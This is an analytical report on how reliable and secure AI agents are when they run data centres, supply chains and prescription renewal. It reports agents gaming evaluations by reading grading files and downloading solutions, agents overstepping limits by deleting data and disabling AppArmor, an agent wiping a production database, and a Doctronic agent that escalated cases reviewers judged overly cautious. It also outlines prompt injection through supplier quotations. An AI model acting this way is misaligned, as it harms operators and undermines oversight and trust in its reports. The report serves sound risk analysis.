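# Security and reliability trade-offs when AI agents run data centres, supply chains and healthcare systems

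## What agents do in the three sectors, and what the trade-off is

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on text that produces text) that works towards a goal by repeatedly reading information and calling tools that can change other systems. A tool is any function the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. A tool might search server logs, query a stock database or send a prescription to a pharmacy. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into calls, gives the model context and limits what it can access. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model with quite different risks, because one harness only lets the model read patient records and the other lets it enter orders.

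Operators of data centres, supply chains and healthcare systems have begun to give agents tools that can change a system as well as read from it. These changes, called write actions, include restarting a server, placing an order and changing a prescription. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, separates read tools from write tools and adds a middle case, in which an agent may draft a change but has no permission to apply it. Operation is "unattended" when the agent takes write actions without a person approving each one.

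### One turn of the loop

Whatever the sector, the agent observes, diagnoses, acts and verifies.

Bilal and colleagues give the example of a web service that becomes too slow after a routine software update. The agent first looks up recent changes and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries on the telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces operators use to monitor a computer system), choosing ones that will help distinguish between possible causes. Next it proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. The harness checks the remedy against policy and tries it on a small part of the system first, with a trigger that reverses the change if things get worse. Within minutes, the same metrics show whether the remedy worked.

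Suppose a warehouse holds 600 units of an item and sells 120 a day. The stock will last five days, but the next delivery is eight days away. The agent traces the gap to a late shipment, calculates that the warehouse will be 360 units short, and orders 360 from a second supplier that charges more but delivers in four days. A confirmation arrives within the hour, but it shows only that the supplier accepted the order. Someone would have to count the stock on the shelf to find out whether the figure of 600 was correct.

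In the US state of Utah, the company Doctronic has run a pilot of prescription renewal by an AI agent since January 2026, under a temporary waiver of state rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the agent verifies the medication, screens for new side effects, checks drug interactions and allergies, and asks whether the drug still works. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the pilot's first phase, the agent only drafts renewals, and a physician authorises each one before it goes to the pharmacy. Verifying the outcome is the weak step, because a wrong renewal may not cause harm until weeks later and the agent receives no metric that would show it.

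An agent gets feedback on its actions within minutes when it runs a web service, within days when it runs a warehouse, and within weeks, if at all, when it treats a patient. The longer the delay, the more times the agent can repeat a mistake before the first result comes in.

### Errors, attacks and overreach

An honest mistake can cause an error without any attacker. If the warehouse staff forgot to scan a pallet of 360 units, the true stock was 960, enough for the full eight days, and the agent calculated correctly but placed an unnecessary order at a premium price.

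An attacker can also cause the same order deliberately. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to steer what the agent does. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and has no dependable way to distinguish them. A supplier's quotation can therefore contain an instruction aimed at the buyer's agent. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, points out in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that the attacker need not break into the network, and that a hijacked agent can look exactly like one doing its job until the outcome is apparent. Attackers can also get in through the agent's connections, for instance by compromising a tool or stealing a credential.

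Overreach occurs when an agent pursues its operator's goal by means the operator never allowed. In an example from the Five Eyes security agencies, reported in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, an agent tasked with maximising uptime disables security updates because they force reboots.

An operator can learn little about an agent's security from evidence that it is reliable in ordinary use. About three months into the Utah pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. The same page mentions that an outside red team (testers who play the attacker) found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. Both findings can be true because an attacker can choose answers that ordinary patients, who respond honestly, wouldn't give.

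Containment measures limit how much harm a wrong or hijacked agent can do, and they work before anyone knows what caused the problem. They usually aim to limit the blast radius, which is the set of systems, records or people that one wrong action can affect. For example, a spending cap on a purchasing agent limits the loss whether the cause is a wrong stock count, an instruction planted by an attacker or an overzealous reading of "never run out".

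### Speed against spread

The case for letting agents run unattended is that they act quickly. When a service fails at night, an agent can restart it in two minutes, while users would otherwise wait an hour for an engineer to wake up and read the logs. But an agent can do damage just as quickly. ITPro mentions one that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds, less time than a person needs to read the alert.

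Limiting the damage from bad changes slows down good ones, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose an agent repairs a fault by changing a setting on 200 servers, one every three seconds, which takes ten minutes. Engineers need five minutes to notice a bad change and stop it, by which time it has reached 100 servers. If the harness instead changes two servers and waits five minutes before continuing, a bad change reaches only those two, but a good one takes fifteen minutes instead of ten. If the agent is right in 95 incidents out of 100, the pause adds 475 minutes of disruption across the good repairs. It reduces total disruption only if it prevents an average of more than 95 minutes for each of the five bad changes. The pause is clearly worthwhile for a change that might take down the whole service, but probably not for a harmless restart.

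Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals on which the first physician wanted more information, and about 87 patients whom the agent delayed unnecessarily in the reviewers' judgment. A second physician sided with the agent on most of the 65, leaving roughly 22 that neither reviewer endorsed. Doctronic's co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more. That would spare some of the 87 patients a delay, but nobody has yet published how many bad renewals it would let through. These figures are rough because the sample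 is small and the reviewers are Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

The remaining downside is the effect on staffing. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), a press release from a market-research firm, covers 96 US healthcare organisations with an agent in production. Of these, 13.5% had eliminated occupied positions, and 25.0% had increased oversight or quality staff.

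How the bargain comes out depends on the sector, and the entries below are rules of thumb with plenty of exceptions.

| Sector | How fast delay does harm | How far operators can undo an action | Outsiders who can write to what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Seconds to minutes once a service fails | Mostly: settings and software versions can go back, but deleted data returns only from a backup | Users whose requests end up in logs, customers who open support tickets, authors of outside software |
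| Supply chains | Hours for a stopped production line, days or weeks for a shelf | Partly: a buyer can often cancel before shipment, sometimes for a fee, and afterwards pays for a return | Suppliers, carriers and customers, through quotations, invoices and messages |
| Healthcare | Minutes in an emergency, days for a routine renewal | Only until the patient takes the drug | Patients, other clinics, pharmacies and insurers |

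Agents have the most to offer unattended in data centres in two respects, since delay does the most harm there and changes can be reversed most reliably. But a single change can reach every server in the building, and anyone with a web browser can put text into the logs that agents read. Routine prescription renewals are nearly the opposite case, because a day's wait for a physician does most patients little harm and a tablet can't be taken back once swallowed.

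The last column of the table also grows as the agent becomes more useful. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Such access would let the agent catch what the patient forgot to mention. It would also expose the model to text from every clinic that ever wrote in that record.

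### How far deployment had gone in 2026

The best count for data centres comes from Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that researchers had evaluated. Eight of them only read data and diagnose problems. The other five can propose changes or carry them out within narrow limits, and four of those five ran in controlled settings such as testbeds rather than on live infrastructure. None had been evaluated across the full chain from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback (restoring the system to its state before the action). The count covers only published systems, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies run agents they describe only in engineering reports or not at all.

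InfoQ (2026) reported in April that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had made its DevOps Agent generally available. AWS calls the product an "autonomous teammate". According to AWS, the agent investigates an incident, identifies the root cause and provides a mitigation plan with steps to resolve the fault, validate the result and revert the change if necessary. It can also write instructions for a second agent to implement. Customers can therefore buy automated investigation as a standard product, but those who want unattended repair have to decide separately who or what carries out the plan.

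Figures for supply chains vary so widely that they almost certainly don't measure the same thing, and many come from firms with a commercial interest. The consultancy Deloitte cites a study in which more than half of supply-chain executives report deploying agents. *How Far Will AI Agents Go?*, an undated survey by Economist Impact and the procurement-software vendor GEP, reports that 40% of firms use agents in cross-functional roles. By contrast, MH&L's *42% of Logistics Leaders Still Holding Back on Agentic AI* describes a November 2025 survey of more than 2,000 North American executives, in which only a small minority had even an active pilot and 23% planned one within a year. In 2026, the analyst firm HFS Research, working with the services company Genpact, found that 13% of supply-chain leaders had deployed AI of any kind in one or more areas and another 25% were piloting it.

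The lower figures are more believable. If 13% have deployed any AI, half cannot have deployed agents, unless "agent" includes ordinary automation or the respondents were unusually keen on AI. None of these surveys separates read access from write access. The closest is a retail report by the vendor Inspectorio, *AI is in Your Supply Chain. Is it Actually Working?*, in which quality inspection leads AI use at 74%, while higher-stakes decisions in sourcing and production remain largely manual. BCG, another consultancy, also reports that most companies' efforts are in master data, forecasting and limited automation. The available measurements suggest that agents placing orders unattended were still the exception in 2026.

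Healthcare has the clearest record of the three sectors, and agents' authority there varies with the task. They routinely write drafts for staff. At Providence, a system of 51 US hospitals, staff accepted 84% of AI drafts across 14 workflows in the first week after a July 2026 upgrade of its software from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. The figure comes from an executive's post cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence's AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*. Busy staff may accept drafts that contain errors, so the acceptance rate may differ from the accuracy rate.

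Healthcare agents routinely have write access to appointments. *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that patients of Ochsner Health in New Orleans have rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments through Epic's assistant Emmie, saving nearly 750 staff hours. The saving is modest, at about three minutes per appointment, and a phone call can reverse the change. PolyAI (2026), which sells voice agents, announced in August that PDS Health was using its product across more than 1,100 dental and medical offices, where the rescheduling function had gone live only in June. According to Ewbank, Amazon has gone further by offering more than 200 million Prime members a health agent that interprets laboratory results, manages appointments and supports prescriptions without involving a clinician in every routine exchange. She doesn't say how many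 members use it.

AI prescribing is still at the pilot stage. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, Associated Press, 2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. In October, a physician still had to approve every refill, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October, covering refills, acne treatment and physical-therapy plans (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the first in which an AI program writes an initial prescription. It covers eight topical medicines, and a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*,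 2026).

Black Book Research reports that 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators have at least one live agentic workflow, which is consistent with this pattern if most of those workflows are clerical. The firm warns that it hand-picked the panel, so the figure is not a national rate.

Clerical agents are also gaining access to more software. On 21 October 2026, Epic launched a feature that lets its agents read from and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Each application that a hospital connects in this way increases the damage the agent could do and gives outsiders another place where they might plant text to manipulate it.

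## Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough

Before letting an agent take write actions unattended, an operator needs an estimate of how often it will get them wrong. Developers usually offer a success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored test tasks. Whether a 99% success rate is high enough depends on how many steps the work takes, how often the agent repeats it and how much harm one failure does.

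### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. If it gets 99% of steps right, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.98% of steps right, which is about one wrong step in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

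That calculation assumes nothing catches the agent's mistakes. Suppose instead that the harness checks each step before a mistake can do harm, catches 90% of failures and lets the agent retry once. A step then succeeds if the agent gets it right the first time (0.99), or if it fails, the check catches the failure and the retry works (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, about 0.009). This raises the chance of success to about 0.9989 per step, and the chance of completing all 50 steps from 0.61 to about 0.95.

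The check missed more than 90% of the remaining failures, so a second retry would hardly help. But if the check caught 99% of failed steps, the same agent would complete 99% of its tasks. Checking each step for ten seconds adds more than eight minutes to a 50-step task, and every false alarm adds a needless retry.

The check must also test the result itself and ignore the agent's report of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external test accepted only 44% of its submissions.

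Steps in real tasks are not independent, which can make an agent more or less reliable than p^n predicts. The chance of completing a task depends on each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. If that chance rises as the task proceeds, the agent does better than p^n, as happens when errors cluster in difficult cases. Suppose nine in ten purchase orders are routine and the agent has a 99.9% chance of success at each step, while the tenth involves an unusual contract and the chance is only 90.9%. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes about 86% of its 50-step tasks. It fails on nearly every unusual contract, which is manageable if the harness can recognise those contracts and send them to a person.

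An agent's success rate on a task of n steps falls below p^n when later steps are harder than the ones testers used to estimate p, the success rate per step. Later steps can be harder because old material builds up in the model's context, the system may change while the agent works on it, and a small misreading early on can affect everything that follows. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first 30 steps and 97% on each of the last 20 completes only about 40% of its tasks, compared with the 61% that testers would have estimated from short tests.

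The check may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if a second copy of the same model does the checking. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding reviewing agents cannot eliminate a risk when all the agents rely on the same incomplete requirements.

### One agent, three scores

When testers run an agent several times on each task, the mean score is the share of all attempts that succeed. Best-of-k, often written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.8^3, or 51.2%.

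The mean suits a purchasing manager who wants to know how many of 10,000 orders will need correcting. Best-of-k suits work where someone can easily discard failures, such as drafting a software fix and running it against trustworthy tests. It is a poor guide to prescribing, because clinicians don't give a patient several prescriptions and keep the best one. Pass^k suits a job the agent must get right every time, such as a nightly restocking run. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure resembles failure in the deployment.

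The gap between best-of-k and pass^k also reveals something that the mean conceals. Compare two agents that both average 80%:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always solves 8 tasks in 10, never the other 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 99.2% | 80% |
| Three successes in three attempts | 51.2% | 80% |

The second agent is much easier to manage, because its operator can find the two tasks it always fails and stop assigning them. To tell the agents apart, testers must calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because cubing the overall mean gives 51.2% for both.

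Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs an agent six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed half the time overall. It would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance.

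### What a success rate leaves out

The broadest study of agent reliability so far is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to split reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs under identical conditions give the same outcome, by similar actions and at similar cost.
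- Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user phrases the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, altered data formats and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. A language model then judged whether the agent broke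 any rules during the task.

Over the 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though the newer models were substantially more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to take similar actions on each run but in varying order, which makes their work harder to audit. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

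The results on confidence matter for deciding when an agent should hand a case to a person. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. However, an agent that succeeds on 90% of requests and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the failures. That requires discrimination, the ability to give lower confidence to the cases that go wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

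Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests will fail. With perfect discrimination, the agent is less confident in every failure than in any success, so a person who reviews the 100 least confident cases catches them all. If confidence is unrelated to failure, reviewing 200 cases catches about 20 failures.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which should concern anyone planning to let an agent place orders.

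The main finding, that gains were small, needs some qualification. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a good average could hide rare disasters, but safety is one of the areas where models improved most. They measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)^2 for a task with success rate p, averaged over the tasks. An agent that never solves a task scores 1, the same as one that always does, and an agent that solves it half the time scores 0. A model therefore loses points when it goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it. The formula may partly explain another finding, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Pass^k does not have this problem, because an agent that always fails scores 0.

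The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and no deliberate attacks. The researchers also switched off the random sampling that models normally use to choose words where they could, which they acknowledge may make agents look more reliable than they are in use. Even so, the repeated runs reveal an inconsistency that a single run per task cannot show.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

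METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying experts to do it, and then fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

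When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. The model had solved so many of the hardest tasks that few were left to show where it would fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the chart as showing a horizon of about four hours for the same model at 80% reliability.

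*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

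An operator may need far more than 80% reliability. At a site where agents take 2,000 write actions a day, even 99.9% reliability means two wrong actions daily. METR doesn't publish a time horizon even for 99% reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

By rough extrapolation, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours would be 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take just under a minute or less. On METR's type of curve, this model's odds of success equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task. A four-hour task therefore has odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. Reliability of 99.9% requires odds of 999 to 1, so the task can be no longer than 16 hours divided by 999.

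The one-minute figure is a poor basis for planning, because the curve probably has the wrong shape for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. If so, splitting a 30-minute job into two-minute pieces may do little to make the agent more reliable on each piece, and it would then have to get fifteen pieces right.

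METR's tasks also differ from operational work in ways that make agents look more capable. They are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can score. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences from real work, which includes that agents don't have to coordinate with other agents and that very few tasks are "punishing". In a hospital or a live data centre, some mistakes have severe consequences.

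Agents do much worse on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

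Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He is arguing against forecasts of very fast progress, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. But even if the OpenAI figure were five times higher, it would be well short of four hours. Agents are improving on both measures, but an operator still can't judge the reliability of a purchasing or prescribing agent from a chart of software tasks. Operators need tests drawn from the work itself, such as InfraBench for data centres.

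### What a clean record proves

Operators who test an agent on their own work need to know how many runs are enough. If an agent fails in a fraction f of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

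If the physician checking the first 100 patients' prescriptions in Utah's acne pilot found no faults, the rule of three would put the rate of faulty prescriptions below about 3%. Up to about 300 of the next 10,000 patients could still receive faulty prescriptions.

Testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. At ten minutes each, these runs take 5,000 hours of computing, or about two days with 100 copies of the agent running at once. Checking the results may cost far more. If a physician has to spend five minutes on each, the review takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If a single run fails, testers need about 47,000 runs in total.

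The rule holds only if the test runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running 100 tasks 300 times each produces 30,000 runs but covers only 100 situations. A new version of the model or the harness is in effect a new agent, so its operator cannot simply carry over the old count. The rule also does not cover attackers, because they choose their inputs.

Krentsel and colleagues describe two gaps that no number of test runs will close. The written requirements may omit something people want, and the test environment may omit something that happens in the real world. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. It achieved a sixfold gain by not storing the data at all. The program still passed every correctness test because the test values were predictable and it could regenerate them on request, so thirty thousand more runs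 of the same test would not have revealed the fault.

Testing is least adequate for rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through flying alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore also analyse how a system can fail. For an agent, it is often more practical to limit the damage a failure can do.

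Suppose a purchasing agent has placed 1,000 orders without a mistake, so that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the worst possible order would lose the company $1 million, the average loss could still be as high as $3,000 per order. If the harness caps each order at $5,000, that figure drops to $15. Testing alone would take 200,000 clean orders to reach the same figure. With the cap, a buyer has to handle the larger orders. If those are 4% of the total and take ten minutes each, the buyer spends just under seven hours per 1,000 orders. The agent could still repeat the same $5,000 mistake all night, so the harness also needs a limit on the daily total.

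## Repairing faults and controlling equipment in data centres

Agents are easier to test on realistic work in data centres than in supply chains or healthcare, because engineers can run a copy of a service, break it on purpose and see whether the agent repairs it. Several research teams did this in 2026. The best agents usually restored the service when they had only one incident to handle. But they often left part of the job undone, and a few agents destroyed data or weakened security while working.

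### From alert to repair

Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep online services running. These services often consist of many small programs spread across many servers. Software such as Kubernetes starts these programs, connects them and restarts them when they crash.

An agent that repairs faults starts from an alert, such as a jump in failed requests. For one test problem in *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) broke a copy of a social network in two places at once. A wrong port number cut off the program that handles user IDs, so users' requests failed. A separate scheduling error kept a monitoring program from starting, which no user would notice. To handle this well, an agent would trace a failed request to the program that doesn't answer, compare the port in its settings with the one other programs call, correct the setting and confirm that requests succeed again before turning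 to the monitoring program.

Agents mostly gather information when they repair faults. In SREGym, they ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first changed anything. They also tended to blame the first anomaly that seemed plausible. When the researchers added harmless disturbances, such as programs that crashed and recovered by themselves, every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 73% to 63%. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because the evidence was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

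An agent that misdiagnoses a fault usually only wastes time, as long as it doesn't change anything. But a wrong repair changes a system that other programs depend on, so it can add a second fault or erase the evidence needed to identify the first.

Repair is also harder to get right. An agent may identify the faulty program and still choose the wrong remedy, apply it too broadly or make a change that disappears at the next restart. When agents in SREGym had the right diagnosis, they repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of cases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies with worse results. In R2Act, agents chose an invalid recovery action for 40% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In DBA-Bench, the best automated method safely repaired 17.9% of faults, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

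SREGym's agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed, either by applying a familiar fix for the symptom or by trying again when the failure persisted. These repairs end the outage but may leave the operator with the wrong explanation for it.

### What agents leave unfinished

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assessed more than whether service was restored. It tested 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with one of five command-line harnesses, on 12 tasks that ranged from restoring a server's power to deploying a storage cluster. Each configuration attempted each task three times, on a freshly built system each time and usually with a 30-minute limit. The agents had root access (unrestricted control of a machine), and nobody intervened.

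On most tasks, an attempt scores between 0 and 1, depending on which checks the final system passes, and checks that agents rarely pass count more. An attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest one might score 0.53. The best configuration, Anthropic's Fable 5 model in Claude Code, averaged 89.2%, and the weakest averaged 45.5%. The model made a large difference, since the older Sonnet 4.6, also in Claude Code, averaged 52.6%.

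Fable 5 completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly, or 77.8%. Its scores for each task imply that it completed eight of the 12 tasks perfectly all three times, a pass^3 of 67%. It had mixed results on two tasks and never completed the other two perfectly.

Gao and colleagues also sorted the checks by purpose. Agents passed 91.5% of functional checks, which test whether the service works, and 80.9% of durability checks, which test whether the repair survives a restart. They passed only 38.9% of cleanup checks, which test for leftovers such as stale settings, but all 486 cleanup results come from two tasks. Agents passed 44% of the 432 checks in a repair of inconsistent settings on a job scheduler, and one of the 54 in a task called Pelican.

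The Pelican task reproduces an incident at a university computing centre that uses the Pelican software to share research data. After someone rebuilt a server, its new cryptographic identity didn't match the one in a shared registry, so clients couldn't get their data. A complete repair has to correct the registry, restore the services that depend on it and clear the marker showing that the incident is open. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys. Others corrected the mismatch but cut off another server. Strong attempts passed 14 of the 15 checks but left the marker in place. Only one attempt, by the Grok 4.5 model, closed the incident completely.

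The agents could not see the checks, so the cleanup rate may have been low partly because nobody had spelled out their cleanup duties. An operator could try listing those duties in the agent's instructions. Otherwise, an engineer has to look for anything the agent left behind. At ten minutes per incident, that takes about 17 hours a month for 100 incidents.

### Damage done during a repair

An agent can destroy data while diagnosing a fault. In one InfraBench task, the agent must recover a database using its write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes until the database copies them into its main file. Opening the database can trigger this copying and remove the log pages the agent needs. Agents in 13 of the 18 configurations made this kind of mistake at least once.

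The harness could prevent the loss by copying the files before the agent runs any diagnostic tool. At 500 megabytes a second, copying a one-terabyte database takes about 33 minutes, which is a long time during an outage. A storage system that supports snapshots can preserve the same state in seconds.

Other agents destroyed data while making repairs. In the tasks that use Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of the same data on several servers, some agents deleted a live copy or wiped a server to force it to rejoin the group. The service may then look healthy, but if the other copies were out of date, the agent may have erased the only current one.

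On the storage-cluster task, one profile in AppArmor, a Linux security control that limits what each program may do, blocked part of the installation. A profile is the set of rules for one program, and some agents dealt with only that profile. Agents in two configurations instead disabled AppArmor broadly on a seven-server deployment. One of these configurations used Claude Opus 4.8, the only model to average a perfect score on the task, so its attempt received full marks even though it removed the protection.

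Gao and colleagues found the deletions and the AppArmor changes by having a language model review the agents' logs. The model flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16%) from 515 attempts. Five made destructive deletions or disabled protections, and the other 22 probed the hidden tests. The rate per command understates the danger. If the five harmful commands came from five different attempts, about one attempt in 100 did serious damage. At that rate, agents handling 1,000 incidents a year at a site would do serious damage in about ten of them.

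The true rate could well be higher. Logs are missing for 133 of the 648 scheduled attempts, including nearly all attempts by two Gemini models. The reviewing model can miss or misjudge a command, and there is no complete record of what it reviewed, so an unflagged agent isn't necessarily safe. The review also took place after the attempts, so it could not have prevented the damage.

The probing also casts doubt on some of the scores. Nineteen of the 22 cases occurred on the database-recovery task. One configuration ran the grading script and read the files that held the scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues disclosed these attempts but kept them in the results.

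Computing costs were low for most models. Fable 5's 36 attempts cost an estimated $57.82 in total, or about $2 for each of its 28 perfect completions. Grok 4.5 achieved 27 perfect completions for $15.47, or about 57 cents each, and the difference of one completion could easily be chance. The most expensive model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost $193.93 for 23 perfect completions, or more than $8 each. Long runs raise costs, and one attempt at the Pelican task took 1,630 steps and about 60 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). A cap on steps would limit these costs but would also end some attempts that would eventually have succeeded.

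### Harder faults and stricter tests

Agents do worse on unfamiliar faults. In SREGym, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the 90 problems when there were no disturbances and 54% when there were. Stratus, an agent that can undo its changes and try again, had the highest repair rate, at 78.5%. But on 13 problems of kinds that older benchmarks lack, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired only 28%. With disturbances added, it managed 49% of the same problems, which suggests that results from only 13 problems are unstable.

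In one of these problems, a disk occasionally returned read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never checked the disk's diagnostics. Another problem was a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has gone. Programs gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown under heavy load caused enough retries to keep the system overloaded. The retry settings and a shortage of computing resources together caused the failure, but no agent identified both.

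Those tests used models from early 2026. ITBench, an older benchmark, has newer scores, but they come from a version that tests only diagnosis, using recorded snapshots of incidents. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, according to a post on Hugging Face. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. Models lose points for blaming parts of the system that weren't the root cause, so long investigations can lower their scores. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%.

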